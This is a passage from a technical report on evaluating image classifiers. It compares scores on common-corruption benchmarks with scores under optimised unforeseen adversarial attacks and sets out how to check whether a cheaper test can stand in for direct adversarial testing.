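| 89 million | 83.8 | 84.9 | 9.7 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| 198 million | 84.3 | 85.8 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 8.5 |

The V2 networks are also more accurate on clean images, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Among the three V1 networks, UA2 rises by about 2.5 points for each point of clean accuracy. At that rate, the higher clean accuracy of the V2 networks would explain about half of their gain in UA2 at each size, though this estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only three networks. Comparing the smallest V2 network with the middle-sized V1 network is a more direct check. Their UA2 scores are within 0.1 points of each other, although the V2 network has lower clean accuracy and less than a third of the parameters.

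Self-supervision may not account for the rest. ConvNeXt-V2 also introduced a layer, global response normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt-V2's developers got disappointing results from masked pretraining alone and found the new layer vital to the network's high accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test a network with only one of the two changes, so their comparison measures the combined effect.

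Normalisation can change a robustness score by itself. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) replaced only the stored statistics in a ResNet-50's normalisation layers, and the model's mCE fell from 76.7 to 64.9. The paper studied a different kind of normalisation and a different score, but its result shows that a normalisation effect on UA2 is plausible.

Adversarial contrastive learning combines adversarial training with self-supervised learning, in which the network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 28.5% accuracy under unforeseen attacks and 64.2% on shifted pictures, compared with 27.9% and 64.6% for the same design with ordinary adversarial training. Li and colleagues judged the benefit marginal.

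For networks without adversarial training, self-supervision seems to help with corruptions more than with attacks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found that six self-supervised methods, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, make networks more robust to corruptions. It also cites a study that found that a classifier built on DINO is no more secure against adversarial examples than one trained on labels.

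### More parameters

Within each ConvNeXt version, where the design stays the same, tripling the number of parameters from 28 to 89 million raised UA2 by about 5 points. Going from 89 to 198 million added 0.9 points for V1 and 4.2 for V2. The largest V2 network, V2-huge, scored 17.7, below V2-large, although its clean accuracy is higher (86.3% against 85.8%). Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that size helps, but with diminishing returns.

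V2-huge's UA2 is 16.1 points higher than ResNet-50's, and almost all of the difference comes from five attacks. Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Gabor, which have no counterpart in ImageNet-C, account for 65% of it, and Elastic accounts for another 30%. JPEG, Pixel and Snow account for the other 5%. V2-huge has 0.0% accuracy under JPEG and 0.7% under Snow, so years of progress on ordinary photographs have brought almost no protection against tuned versions of these distortions.

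Only a few of these networks have published scores on both tests, and the next table pairs those scores. The mCE scores for the ResNets and ResNeXt-101 come from *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, and those for ConvNeXt come from *A ConvNet for the 2020s*.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | mCE (lower is better) | mUAR, 2019 | UA2, 2023 | Same weights in both tests? |
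|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 84.7 | 12.0 | – | probably |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.7 | 13.2 | 1.6 | yes for UA2, probably for mUAR |
| ResNeXt-101 | 89 | 66.7 | 13.4 | – | probably |
| ConvNeXt-V1-tiny | 29 | 53.2 | – | 5.1 | probably |
| ConvNeXt-V1-base | 89 | 46.8 | – | 9.7 | probably |

"Probably" means that both groups appear to have used the same publicly released network, but neither confirmed that the files were identical. For the two ConvNeXt networks, Kaufmann and colleagues used the developers' released weights, and the clean accuracies match to the first decimal place. Kaufmann and colleagues give no mCE for the ConvNeXt-V2 networks or DINOv2.

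Within each edition of ImageNet-UA, networks with a lower mCE also have higher scores under attack. But from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101, mCE improves by 18 points and mUAR by only 1.4. SqueezeNet, a tiny network with an mCE of 104.4, has an mUAR of 12.8, higher than ResNet-18's. Larger networks did worse against the 2019 Fog attack, on which ResNet-18 scored 20.3, ResNet-50 15.8 and ResNeXt-101 14.1.

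The two scores also respond to different improvements. ConvNeXt-V1-tiny is about as large as ResNet-50 but has a newer design and a newer training recipe with heavy data augmentation. Its mCE is 23.5 points lower than ResNet-50's, but its UA2 is only 3.5 points higher. The base version has three times as many parameters as the tiny one, which lowers mCE by another 6.4 points and raises UA2 by 4.6 points. Modern design and training therefore account for most of the progress on corruptions, while size matters more for unforeseen attacks. This pattern rests on only three networks, and clean accuracy improves along with both scores.

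### Size with adversarial training

Li and colleagues measured how size affects adversarially trained networks. The table lists the smallest and largest network from each of three series. Li and colleagues' fitted line predicts accuracy under unforeseen attacks from accuracy under the training attack, and the last column shows how far each network lies above or below that line.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Shifted pictures (%) | Training attack (%) | Unforeseen attacks (%) | Difference from prediction (points) |
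|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 36 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 33.6 | 0.4 |
| WideResNet-106-16, CIFAR-10 | 415 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 33.9 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 26 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 13.7 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 60 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 17.2 | −3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-small, ImageNet | 50 | 39.6 | 52.7 | 26.9 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-large, ImageNet | 198 | 44.1 | 57.8 | 28.0 | −0.6 |

Larger networks do better in all three tests, but in each series they improve least under unforeseen attacks. ResNet-152 scores 11.6 points higher than ResNet-50 under the training attack but only 3.5 points higher under unforeseen ones. In all three series, the larger network does worse under unforeseen attacks than expected from its result under the training attack. Someone who chose a larger network for its better robustness to L-infinity attacks would therefore overestimate its advantage against unforeseen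 ones.

A model's design can matter more than its size. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152 and ViT-B, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, have similar accuracy under the training attack (43.6% and 45.9%). Under unforeseen attacks, ViT-B's accuracy is 23.0% and ResNet-152's is 17.2%. ViT-B is also 5.5 points more accurate on shifted pictures. ConvNeXt-base has almost the same number of parameters as ViT-B and reaches 27.0% under unforeseen attacks. That is slightly below what the line predicts, because its accuracy under the training attack is also about ten points higher than ViT-B's.

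### How far to trust DINOv2's score

DINOv2 scored 27.7 on UA2 without adversarial training. The next-highest score was 25.8, from a ViT-B with L-infinity adversarial training. The ViT-B has much lower clean accuracy than DINOv2 (76.8% compared with 86.1%), and the two networks resist different attacks.

| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large (%) | Adversarially trained ViT-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 |
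| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 |

DINOv2 ranks first because of its score on Kaleidoscope. Without that attack, it would average 25.1 and the adversarially trained network 28.3. Kaleidoscope's random polygons already fool a ResNet-50 before the attack tunes them, so part of DINOv2's lead may come from better average-case robustness.

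The other doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 is unusually high for a network without adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two attacks from AutoAttack. APGD-CE maximises the usual loss, as PGD does, but adjusts its step size as it goes. APGD-T steers the network towards a chosen wrong label, trying several in turn.

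| Network and attack | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, PGD | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2, APGD-CE | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, APGD-CE | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |

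The first row suggests that PGD gets stuck on certain images whatever the limit. Quadrupling the limit should make an attack much stronger, and it halves the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but DINOv2 loses only 2.3 points.

APGD-CE removes almost all of the remaining accuracy with the same loss, so PGD falls short mainly because of how it searches. Its steps may be too large, since each one moves every colour value by about 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 limit.

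A weak attack can reverse the ranking of two models. On ImageNet-100 at 8/255, DINOv2 scored 37.7% under PGD and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 15.7%. Under the stronger attacks, DINOv2 scored 0.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 13.6%.

UA2's eight attacks also use PGD, so if PGD misses errors in DINOv2 when it changes pixels, it may also miss them when it changes snowflakes or polygons. The 27.7 is an upper bound on the true score, and probably a looser one than the scores of adversarially trained networks, which lose only a few points when the attack improves.

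DINOv2's true UA2 may be above zero even though its score under AutoAttack is zero. An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel independently, while the ImageNet-UA attacker has to produce snow, rings or polygons, so it may be unable to cause the errors that AutoAttack found. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, has 0.0% accuracy under ordinary PGD on pixels but a UA2 of 19.2.

The JPEG result is the most doubtful of the eight. The attack changes waves that cover small patches of the picture, so it resembles a pixel attack, and its step size is a fifth of its perturbation limit, almost as coarse as in the PGD test. DINOv2's accuracy of 14.3% under JPEG is close to its 15.3% under PGD, while the other networks in the main results that had no adversarial training have 0.0% to 0.2%. If a better search reduced DINOv2's JPEG accuracy to zero, its UA2 would be 25.9, level with the adversarially trained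 ViT-B.

A harsher assumption is that 15.3% of images resist all eight attacks only because PGD gets stuck on them. Subtracting 15.3 points from each result, with a floor of zero, would leave a UA2 of about 13, still far above ResNet-50's 1.6 but below ConvNeXt-V2-large's score. Kaufmann and colleagues did not run the eight attacks with a stronger search, so the size of the correction is unknown. They suggested using AutoAttack for comparison in future work.

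### Newer vision and vision-language models

A search found no 2025 or 2026 study that measured robustness to both common corruptions and optimised attacks outside the Lp family on the same current models. The newer studies each cover part of the question.

The closest study, *Beyond Classification* (2025), tested three sizes of DINOv2 on PGD attacks and on common distortions such as blur, JPEG compression and conversion to grey. The smallest version was very robust to the distortions, but PGD ruined its results on every metric, even when people could not see the change. Larger versions did better on clean images. The study confirms the gap between average-case and worst-case robustness for DINOv2, but because it used an ordinary pixel attack, it gives no new evidence on snow or polygons tuned against the model.

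Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues list CLIP among the models they evaluated in 2023, but their tables include no score for it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* tested CLIP on everyday distortions and measured, among other things, how much they change its internal representation of an image. It notes that researchers have widely studied the adversarial robustness of such models, but have studied their robustness to common perturbations much less.

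*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested the vision-language models CLIP, SigLIP2 and BLIP2 on difficult images, including ImageNet-A and pictures with misleading text. CLIP's performance fell sharply in classification, segmentation and answering questions about images, while SigLIP2 was comparatively stable at answering questions. Versions of the models with extra robustness training did better on some kinds of difficult image, but they often did worse on standard benchmarks, and their gains did not carry over to other kinds. Nobody tuned ImageNet-A against these models, so results on it are closer to a corruption score than to UA2.

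*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also reports a lack of comprehensive robustness benchmarks for vision-language models. There is a similar gap for vision models trained without text. DINOv3 has an mCE of 19.6, less than half that of ConvNeXt-V1-base, the most robust network in the paired table, but it is still unknown whether its UA2 improved to a similar degree.

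## Whether a corruption benchmark can replace held-out adversarial testing

DINOv3 has a published mCE but no known UA2, so anyone who wants to judge its robustness to unforeseen attacks may be tempted to use the corruption score instead. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The two tests use the same kinds of distortion.
2. Models that do well on one test therefore tend to do well on the other.
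3. This ranking still holds after developers start tuning models to the corruption score.
4. The computation saved is worth more than the occasional wrong ranking.

### Shared distortions

Half of the UA2 attacks have a namesake in ImageNet-C, and mCE agrees closely with accuracy under the unoptimised versions of all eight. Synthetic corruptions such as computer-generated fog can also give a reasonable idea of how a model will perform in the real conditions, which are harder to test. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared synthetic corruptions with ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad conditions. For models that label every pixel, the correlation between performance on the two was 0.78 to 0.86 when measured by mean class accuracy, and 0.69 to 0.77 when measured by the share of pixels labelled correctly.

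Real fog does not adapt to the model, however, and two scores can disagree even when they come from identical pictures. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, ran four automatic measures of image quality on ImageNet-C and compared them with the accuracy of three classifiers on the same files. They had 75 pairs of numbers for each combination, one for every corruption and severity. One of their statistics was Kendall's rank correlation:

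$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs of conditions that both scores put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. The highest value was 0.31, so the quality measure ordered about 65% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Drenkow and Unberath explain that two scores computed from the same image need not be related unless they depend on the same features of it.

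This reasoning comes from tests of quality measures rather than attacks, but it applies to the first step of the argument. Accuracy on random snow depends on how a model handles typical snowfalls, while accuracy on adversarially tuned snow depends on its rarest failures, so the two are not connected just because both tests use snow.

### Whether models rank alike

Within some groups of models, accuracy on distribution-shifted images predicts accuracy under unforeseen attacks. The two had a correlation of +0.89 among twenty ImageNet networks with L-infinity adversarial training. Someone who chose the model with the highest accuracy on shifted images from such a group would usually get one that also does well against unforeseen attacks.

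A corruption benchmark fails as a replacement for held-out adversarial testing on the six versions of ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues compared. The model with the lower mCE has the higher UA2 in only 3 of the 15 pairs, so Kendall's correlation between the two kinds of robustness is −0.6. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which benchmarked 55 ImageNet models, also found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture.

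Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models with AutoAttack, using very small L-infinity limits (0.25/255 to 1/255) so that the models' scores would vary widely. They compared these scores with each model's average on a set of "engineering" benchmarks, which measure accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar pictures. This average explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack, a correlation of about 0.5, and the relationship was not statistically significant at 1/255. The engineering set is broader than ImageNet-C, and the correlations for its individual benchmarks ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Tests of whether a model recognises objects by shape or by texture were among the best predictors.

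An average over corruptions may not measure a single trait. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) evaluated 6,466 small network designs, all trained the same way, on CIFAR-10-C and several attacks. The designs' rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. If a network's rank in fog does little to predict its rank in noise, there is little reason to expect the average of the two to predict its rank against polygons tuned to fool it.

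### Models tuned to the corruption score

Most of the broad augmentation methods keep more than half of their ImageNet-C gains on corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark's. But these gains are in average-case robustness, which does not guarantee robustness to attacks. CARD-Deck and PLAT, which Li and colleagues took from the top of a public corruption ranking, have 0.0% accuracy under unforeseen attacks.

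A moderate correlation also becomes less useful when developers pick the best of many models. Suppose 100 models have normally distributed scores on both tests, with a correlation of 0.6. The model with the best corruption score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on corruptions, but only 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 above average under attack. The best model under attack would be about 2.5 above average. If developers then improve the corruption score by methods that do nothing against attacks, the correlation falls and the corruption score becomes a worse way to choose a model.

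Real rankings can also be least reliable among the best designs. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) adversarially trained the same 6,466 designs and ranked them by clean accuracy and by accuracy under attack. The two rankings agreed well among the weaker designs but differed among the better ones, the ones a developer would choose between.

### What the saving amounts to

ImageNet-C takes 75 forward passes per image, or 3.75 million over the 50,000 validation images. UA2 takes 740 optimisation steps per image (100 each for Gabor, Snow, Pixel and Elastic, 90 each for Glitch and Kaleidoscope, and 80 each for JPEG and Wood), or 37 million over the same set.

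If the backward pass in each step takes as much compute as one or two forward passes, UA2 takes the equivalent of 74 to 111 million forward passes, 20 to 30 times as much compute as ImageNet-C. A machine that runs 2,500 forward passes a second would finish ImageNet-C in 25 minutes and UA2 in 8 to 12 hours. Training a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 115 million steps, so a full UA2 evaluation takes about a third as much compute as ordinary training.

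A developer can avoid most of that cost by attacking fewer images. With 1,000 images, UA2 takes 740,000 steps, or 10 to 15 minutes on the same machine, which is less than the full ImageNet-C run. The price is sampling error. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a UA2 of 20% and 1,000 images, the standard error is at most 1.3 points, which occurs if every image that withstands one attack withstands all eight. If the eight results were independent, it would be about 0.45 points. The 95% margin is therefore between 0.9 and 2.5 points. A sample of this size easily separates an ordinary ResNet-50 (1.6) from the L2-trained one (13.9), but it might not separate the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base (22.3) from ViT-B (25.8). For that comparison, 5,000 images would be safer.

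Attack strength can matter much more than sample size. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 13.2% in Kaufmann and colleagues' 1,000-image experiment and 1.6% in their main evaluation, a gap of more than ten standard errors, so sampling can't explain it. A developer who wants to save computation should use fewer images before weakening the attacks.

The case for using a corruption benchmark instead is stronger when the tester can't get the model's gradients. The ImageNet-UA attacks need gradients, which outside testers often can't get, while anyone who can submit images to a model can run ImageNet-C. The tester should still report the result as average-case robustness, because lacking gradients doesn't make the corruption score a better measure of worst-case robustness.

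### Reporting corruption scores as well, or instead

Ford and colleagues recommended in 2019 that papers on adversarial defences report results on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C in addition to accuracy under attack. One reason was that corruptions expose failures that attacks miss. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 55.3% accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption, compared with 85.7% for the ordinarily trained network. Another reason was that corruption accuracy is much easier to measure. Computing exact adversarial robustness is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Ford and colleagues knew of only one defence paper, out of hundreds, whose results a third party had confirmed.

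Ford and colleagues also tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, such as compressing each picture or randomly resizing it before classification. These defences had seemed to work because attacks could not get a useful gradient from them. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on them. They also pointed out that a model that makes errors on corrupted pictures is already insecure, since an attacker could use those pictures.

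These four reasons support adding a corruption test, but not dropping the attacks. A model that does badly on random fog will also fail against an attacker who can choose the fog, but a model that does well on random fog may still fail against that attacker.

The noise test can also mislead in both directions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested did worse than an ordinary one on ImageNet-C's noise corruptions, although it was far more robust to small attacks. The VOne networks show the opposite problem. Their developers reported that adding a block of layers that simulates part of the visual cortex improved robustness to both common corruptions and adversarial examples. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOne models because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier work may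 have overestimated the models' robustness to attacks, a possible error that a corruption test would not have revealed.

Two recent papers report corruption robustness separately from adversarial robustness, and neither treats a corruption score as evidence of security. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks and also reports its "natural robustness", meaning its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, where it beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.57 points. *AgentHijack* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, defines corruption robustness as average success when errors disturb the agent's environment. It uses "adversarial robustness" for how agents respond to high-risk tasks, such as illegal acts or leaks of private data.

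### Three decisions

A corruption score is of some use for choosing between two models without adversarial training, particularly if they differ in size or generation. ConvNeXt-V1-base, for example, beats ConvNeXt-V1-tiny on both mCE and UA2. The score is less useful for comparing training methods. A developer choosing by mCE would pick a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix over one trained with Mixup, although the Mixup model has the higher UA2 (4.8 against 1.8). The difference is only three points, and neither model is safe against an attacker, since both mislabel at least 95% of the attacked images.

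Relying on the corruption score does the most harm when choosing between an augmented model and an adversarially trained one. Choosing the model with the lower mCE would favour DeepAugment over L2 adversarial training, although DeepAugment's UA2 is almost 11 points lower (3.0 against 13.9). Preferring the higher mCE doesn't work either, because the ordinary ResNet-50 has a higher mCE than the Mixup version but a lower UA2.

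What the corruption score can show is the price of adversarial training on pictures that nobody has attacked. Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. Under the eight distortions at random settings, the DeepAugment model is 17.0 points more accurate than the L2-trained one. Under the optimised versions, the L2-trained model leads by 10.9 points. If a share *a* of distorted pictures comes from attackers, and an error on an attacked picture does *k* times as much damage as any other error, the L2-trained model is the better choice when

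$$10.9\,k\,a > 17.0\,(1-a)$$

If all errors are equally bad, attackers have to supply more than 61% of the distorted pictures. If an error under attack is 100 times as damaging as other errors, 1.5% is enough.

The third decision is whether a new release of a model is worse than the last. Corruption scores can mislead even here, where they seem safest to use because the design and training data stay the same. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network can run on small devices. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 quantised with the PACT method. The attacks have very small limits, such as 0.5/255 for PGD, and the last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set, including AutoAttack.

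| Bits per number | Clean images | ImageNet-C | PGD | All small attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.8 | 38.5 | 44.3 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 77.1 | 39.6 | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| 32 (original) | 76.6 | 40.4 | 25.3 | 3.0 |

A developer who moved from the 4-bit version to the 8-bit version would see slightly better results on clean and corrupted images and approve the release, even though accuracy under PGD had fallen by 16.5 points. Rounding can make gradients less useful to an attacker, so PGD may overstate the 4-bit version's advantage. The advantage shrinks under the full set of attacks but does not disappear. All the quantised models have almost zero accuracy at larger limits, and Xiao and colleagues did not test attacks like those in ImageNet-UA.

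Testing only with attacks would miss other regressions. When Xiao and colleagues stored a ResNet-18 in 2 bits with another method, DoReFa, its accuracy under PGD rose from 14.0% to 26.6%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 32.8% to 23.3%.

### Other cheap stand-ins

Several other tests also cost less than a full UA2 evaluation. The table gives the computation for each photograph.

| Test | Computation per photograph |
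|---|---|
| Full UA2 | 740 steps |
| ImageNet-C | 75 forward passes |
| The eight attacks at random settings | 8 forward passes |
| Attacks tuned against another model | 740 steps once, then 8 forward passes for each new model |
| The eight attacks with 10 steps each | 80 steps |
| L-infinity PGD | 50 steps |

The eight attacks at random settings take the least compute of these tests and cover all the distortions in UA2, including the four that ImageNet-C lacks. But they measure average-case robustness, and across the six ResNet-50s their results conflict with UA2 scores about as strongly as mCE does.

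Attacks tuned against another model seem closer to real adversarial testing, because every picture is produced by optimisation. Kaufmann and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to tune the eight attacks against each of four networks, then tested every network on all the resulting pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its fourth column is the average over pictures tuned against the other three networks.

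| Network | Clean images | Random settings | Tuned against other networks | Tuned against this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 74.7 | 66.7 | 12.2 |
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 6.5 |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 40.7 | 13.2 |

Transferred attacks, which use images tuned against other networks, rank the four networks in the same order as random settings do. The adversarially trained Swin-small ranks third on these images but first, by eight points, when the attacker targets each network directly. A developer who relied on transferred attacks would choose ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, which has little more than half of Swin-small's accuracy under direct attack. Transferred attacks are useful for measuring how a model fares against an attacker who has no access to it, but they are a poor guide to how it fares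 against one who has the weights.

Attacks with fewer steps still search, but less effectively. Kaleidoscope's settings may move by up to 0.1, and each step moves them by 0.005, so ten steps of the standard size cover at most half the range. Larger steps can cover the full range but search it more coarsely. In Xiao and colleagues' tests of 2-bit ResNet-18 networks, a one-step attack left 46.9% accuracy with a quantisation method called LSQ and 37.7% with another called DoReFa. Under the full set of small attacks the order reversed, with 3.7% for LSQ and 5.6% for DoReFa. Ordinary PGD also searched too weakly against DINOv2, which made the model look more robust than it is.

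A well-designed attack can be both fast and strong. Li and colleagues needed 80 evaluations per model, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, and confirmed that it gave similar results. MM5 attacks pixels, so someone would have to build and check an equivalent for snow or polygons.

Accuracy under L-infinity PGD takes about a fifteenth of the computation of UA2 and predicts unforeseen robustness fairly well among networks with similar adversarial training, but it misses differences between kinds of training. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 is more accurate than the L2-trained one under L-infinity PGD (38.9% against 34.1%) but scores lower on UA2. In Li and colleagues' ranking of 396 CIFAR-10 models, a network trained with hypersphere embedding ranked 70th under the usual attack but third when they averaged its results on shifted images and under unforeseen attacks.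 L-infinity PGD also can't rank most models trained without adversarial training, because it reduces their accuracy to about zero. An ordinary ResNet-50 and a Swin-large both score 0.0%, but their UA2 scores are 1.6 and 16.2.

Some measures need no attack, such as the size of the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each colour value. Jung and colleagues found that this size ranked their network designs well for small attacks but not for larger ones. The Jacobian describes how the model responds only to very small changes to a picture, and the ImageNet-UA attacks make much larger changes.

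### How to validate a stand-in

Someone who still wants to replace UA2 with a test that takes less compute can first check how well that test predicts UA2 on models that have both scores.

1. Choose models that match the decision. If the choice will be between augmented and adversarially trained networks, include several of each, with different training radii and sizes. Include models that developers have tuned to the cheap test, and plenty of strong models, since rankings tend to disagree near the top. Thirty models is a sensible minimum. If two scores are unrelated, Kendall's correlation still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.36 for six models and 0.13 for thirty.

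2. Keep a record of the models that drop out. Hoak and colleagues started with 197 available models and ended with 118. Most of the losses were due to files that would not load or models that did not fit ImageNet, but the seven VOne models dropped out because the attack failed on them. Such models need an attack that works, because leaving them out removes the cases most likely to mislead.

3. Compute Kendall's correlation between the cheap score and UA2, both across all models and within each type of training. Resample the models to get a 95% interval, much as Drenkow and Unberath did with their data. Do the same for clean accuracy, which costs almost nothing to measure. A stand-in that does no better than clean accuracy adds nothing.

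4. Measure the loss from a wrong choice, which is the UA2 of the best model minus the UA2 of the model that the cheap test would select. For the six ResNet-50s and mCE, the loss is the 10.9 points between L2 adversarial training and DeepAugment.

5. Set the threshold before looking at the results. One reasonable rule requires the lower end of the interval for Kendall's correlation to be at least 0.6, so that the cheap test orders about 80% of pairs correctly. The loss from a wrong choice should also be no more than 2.5 points, the largest margin of error for attacking 1,000 images at a UA2 of 20. A stand-in with a larger loss is worse than a direct test that costs less than ImageNet-C.

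6. Keep some attacks unused. The eleven extra attacks in ImageNet-UA are available for designing and adjusting the stand-in, and the eight main ones should serve only for the final check. Use several attack sizes too. In the 2019 experiments of Kang, Sun and colleagues, an L2-trained ResNet-50 seemed to resist Elastic at small sizes, but its accuracy collapsed at large ones.

7. Repeat the check when the models change. A stand-in validated on ResNets may fail on a network like DINOv2, so attack a sample of images from each new kind of model directly, with a stronger search than PGD.
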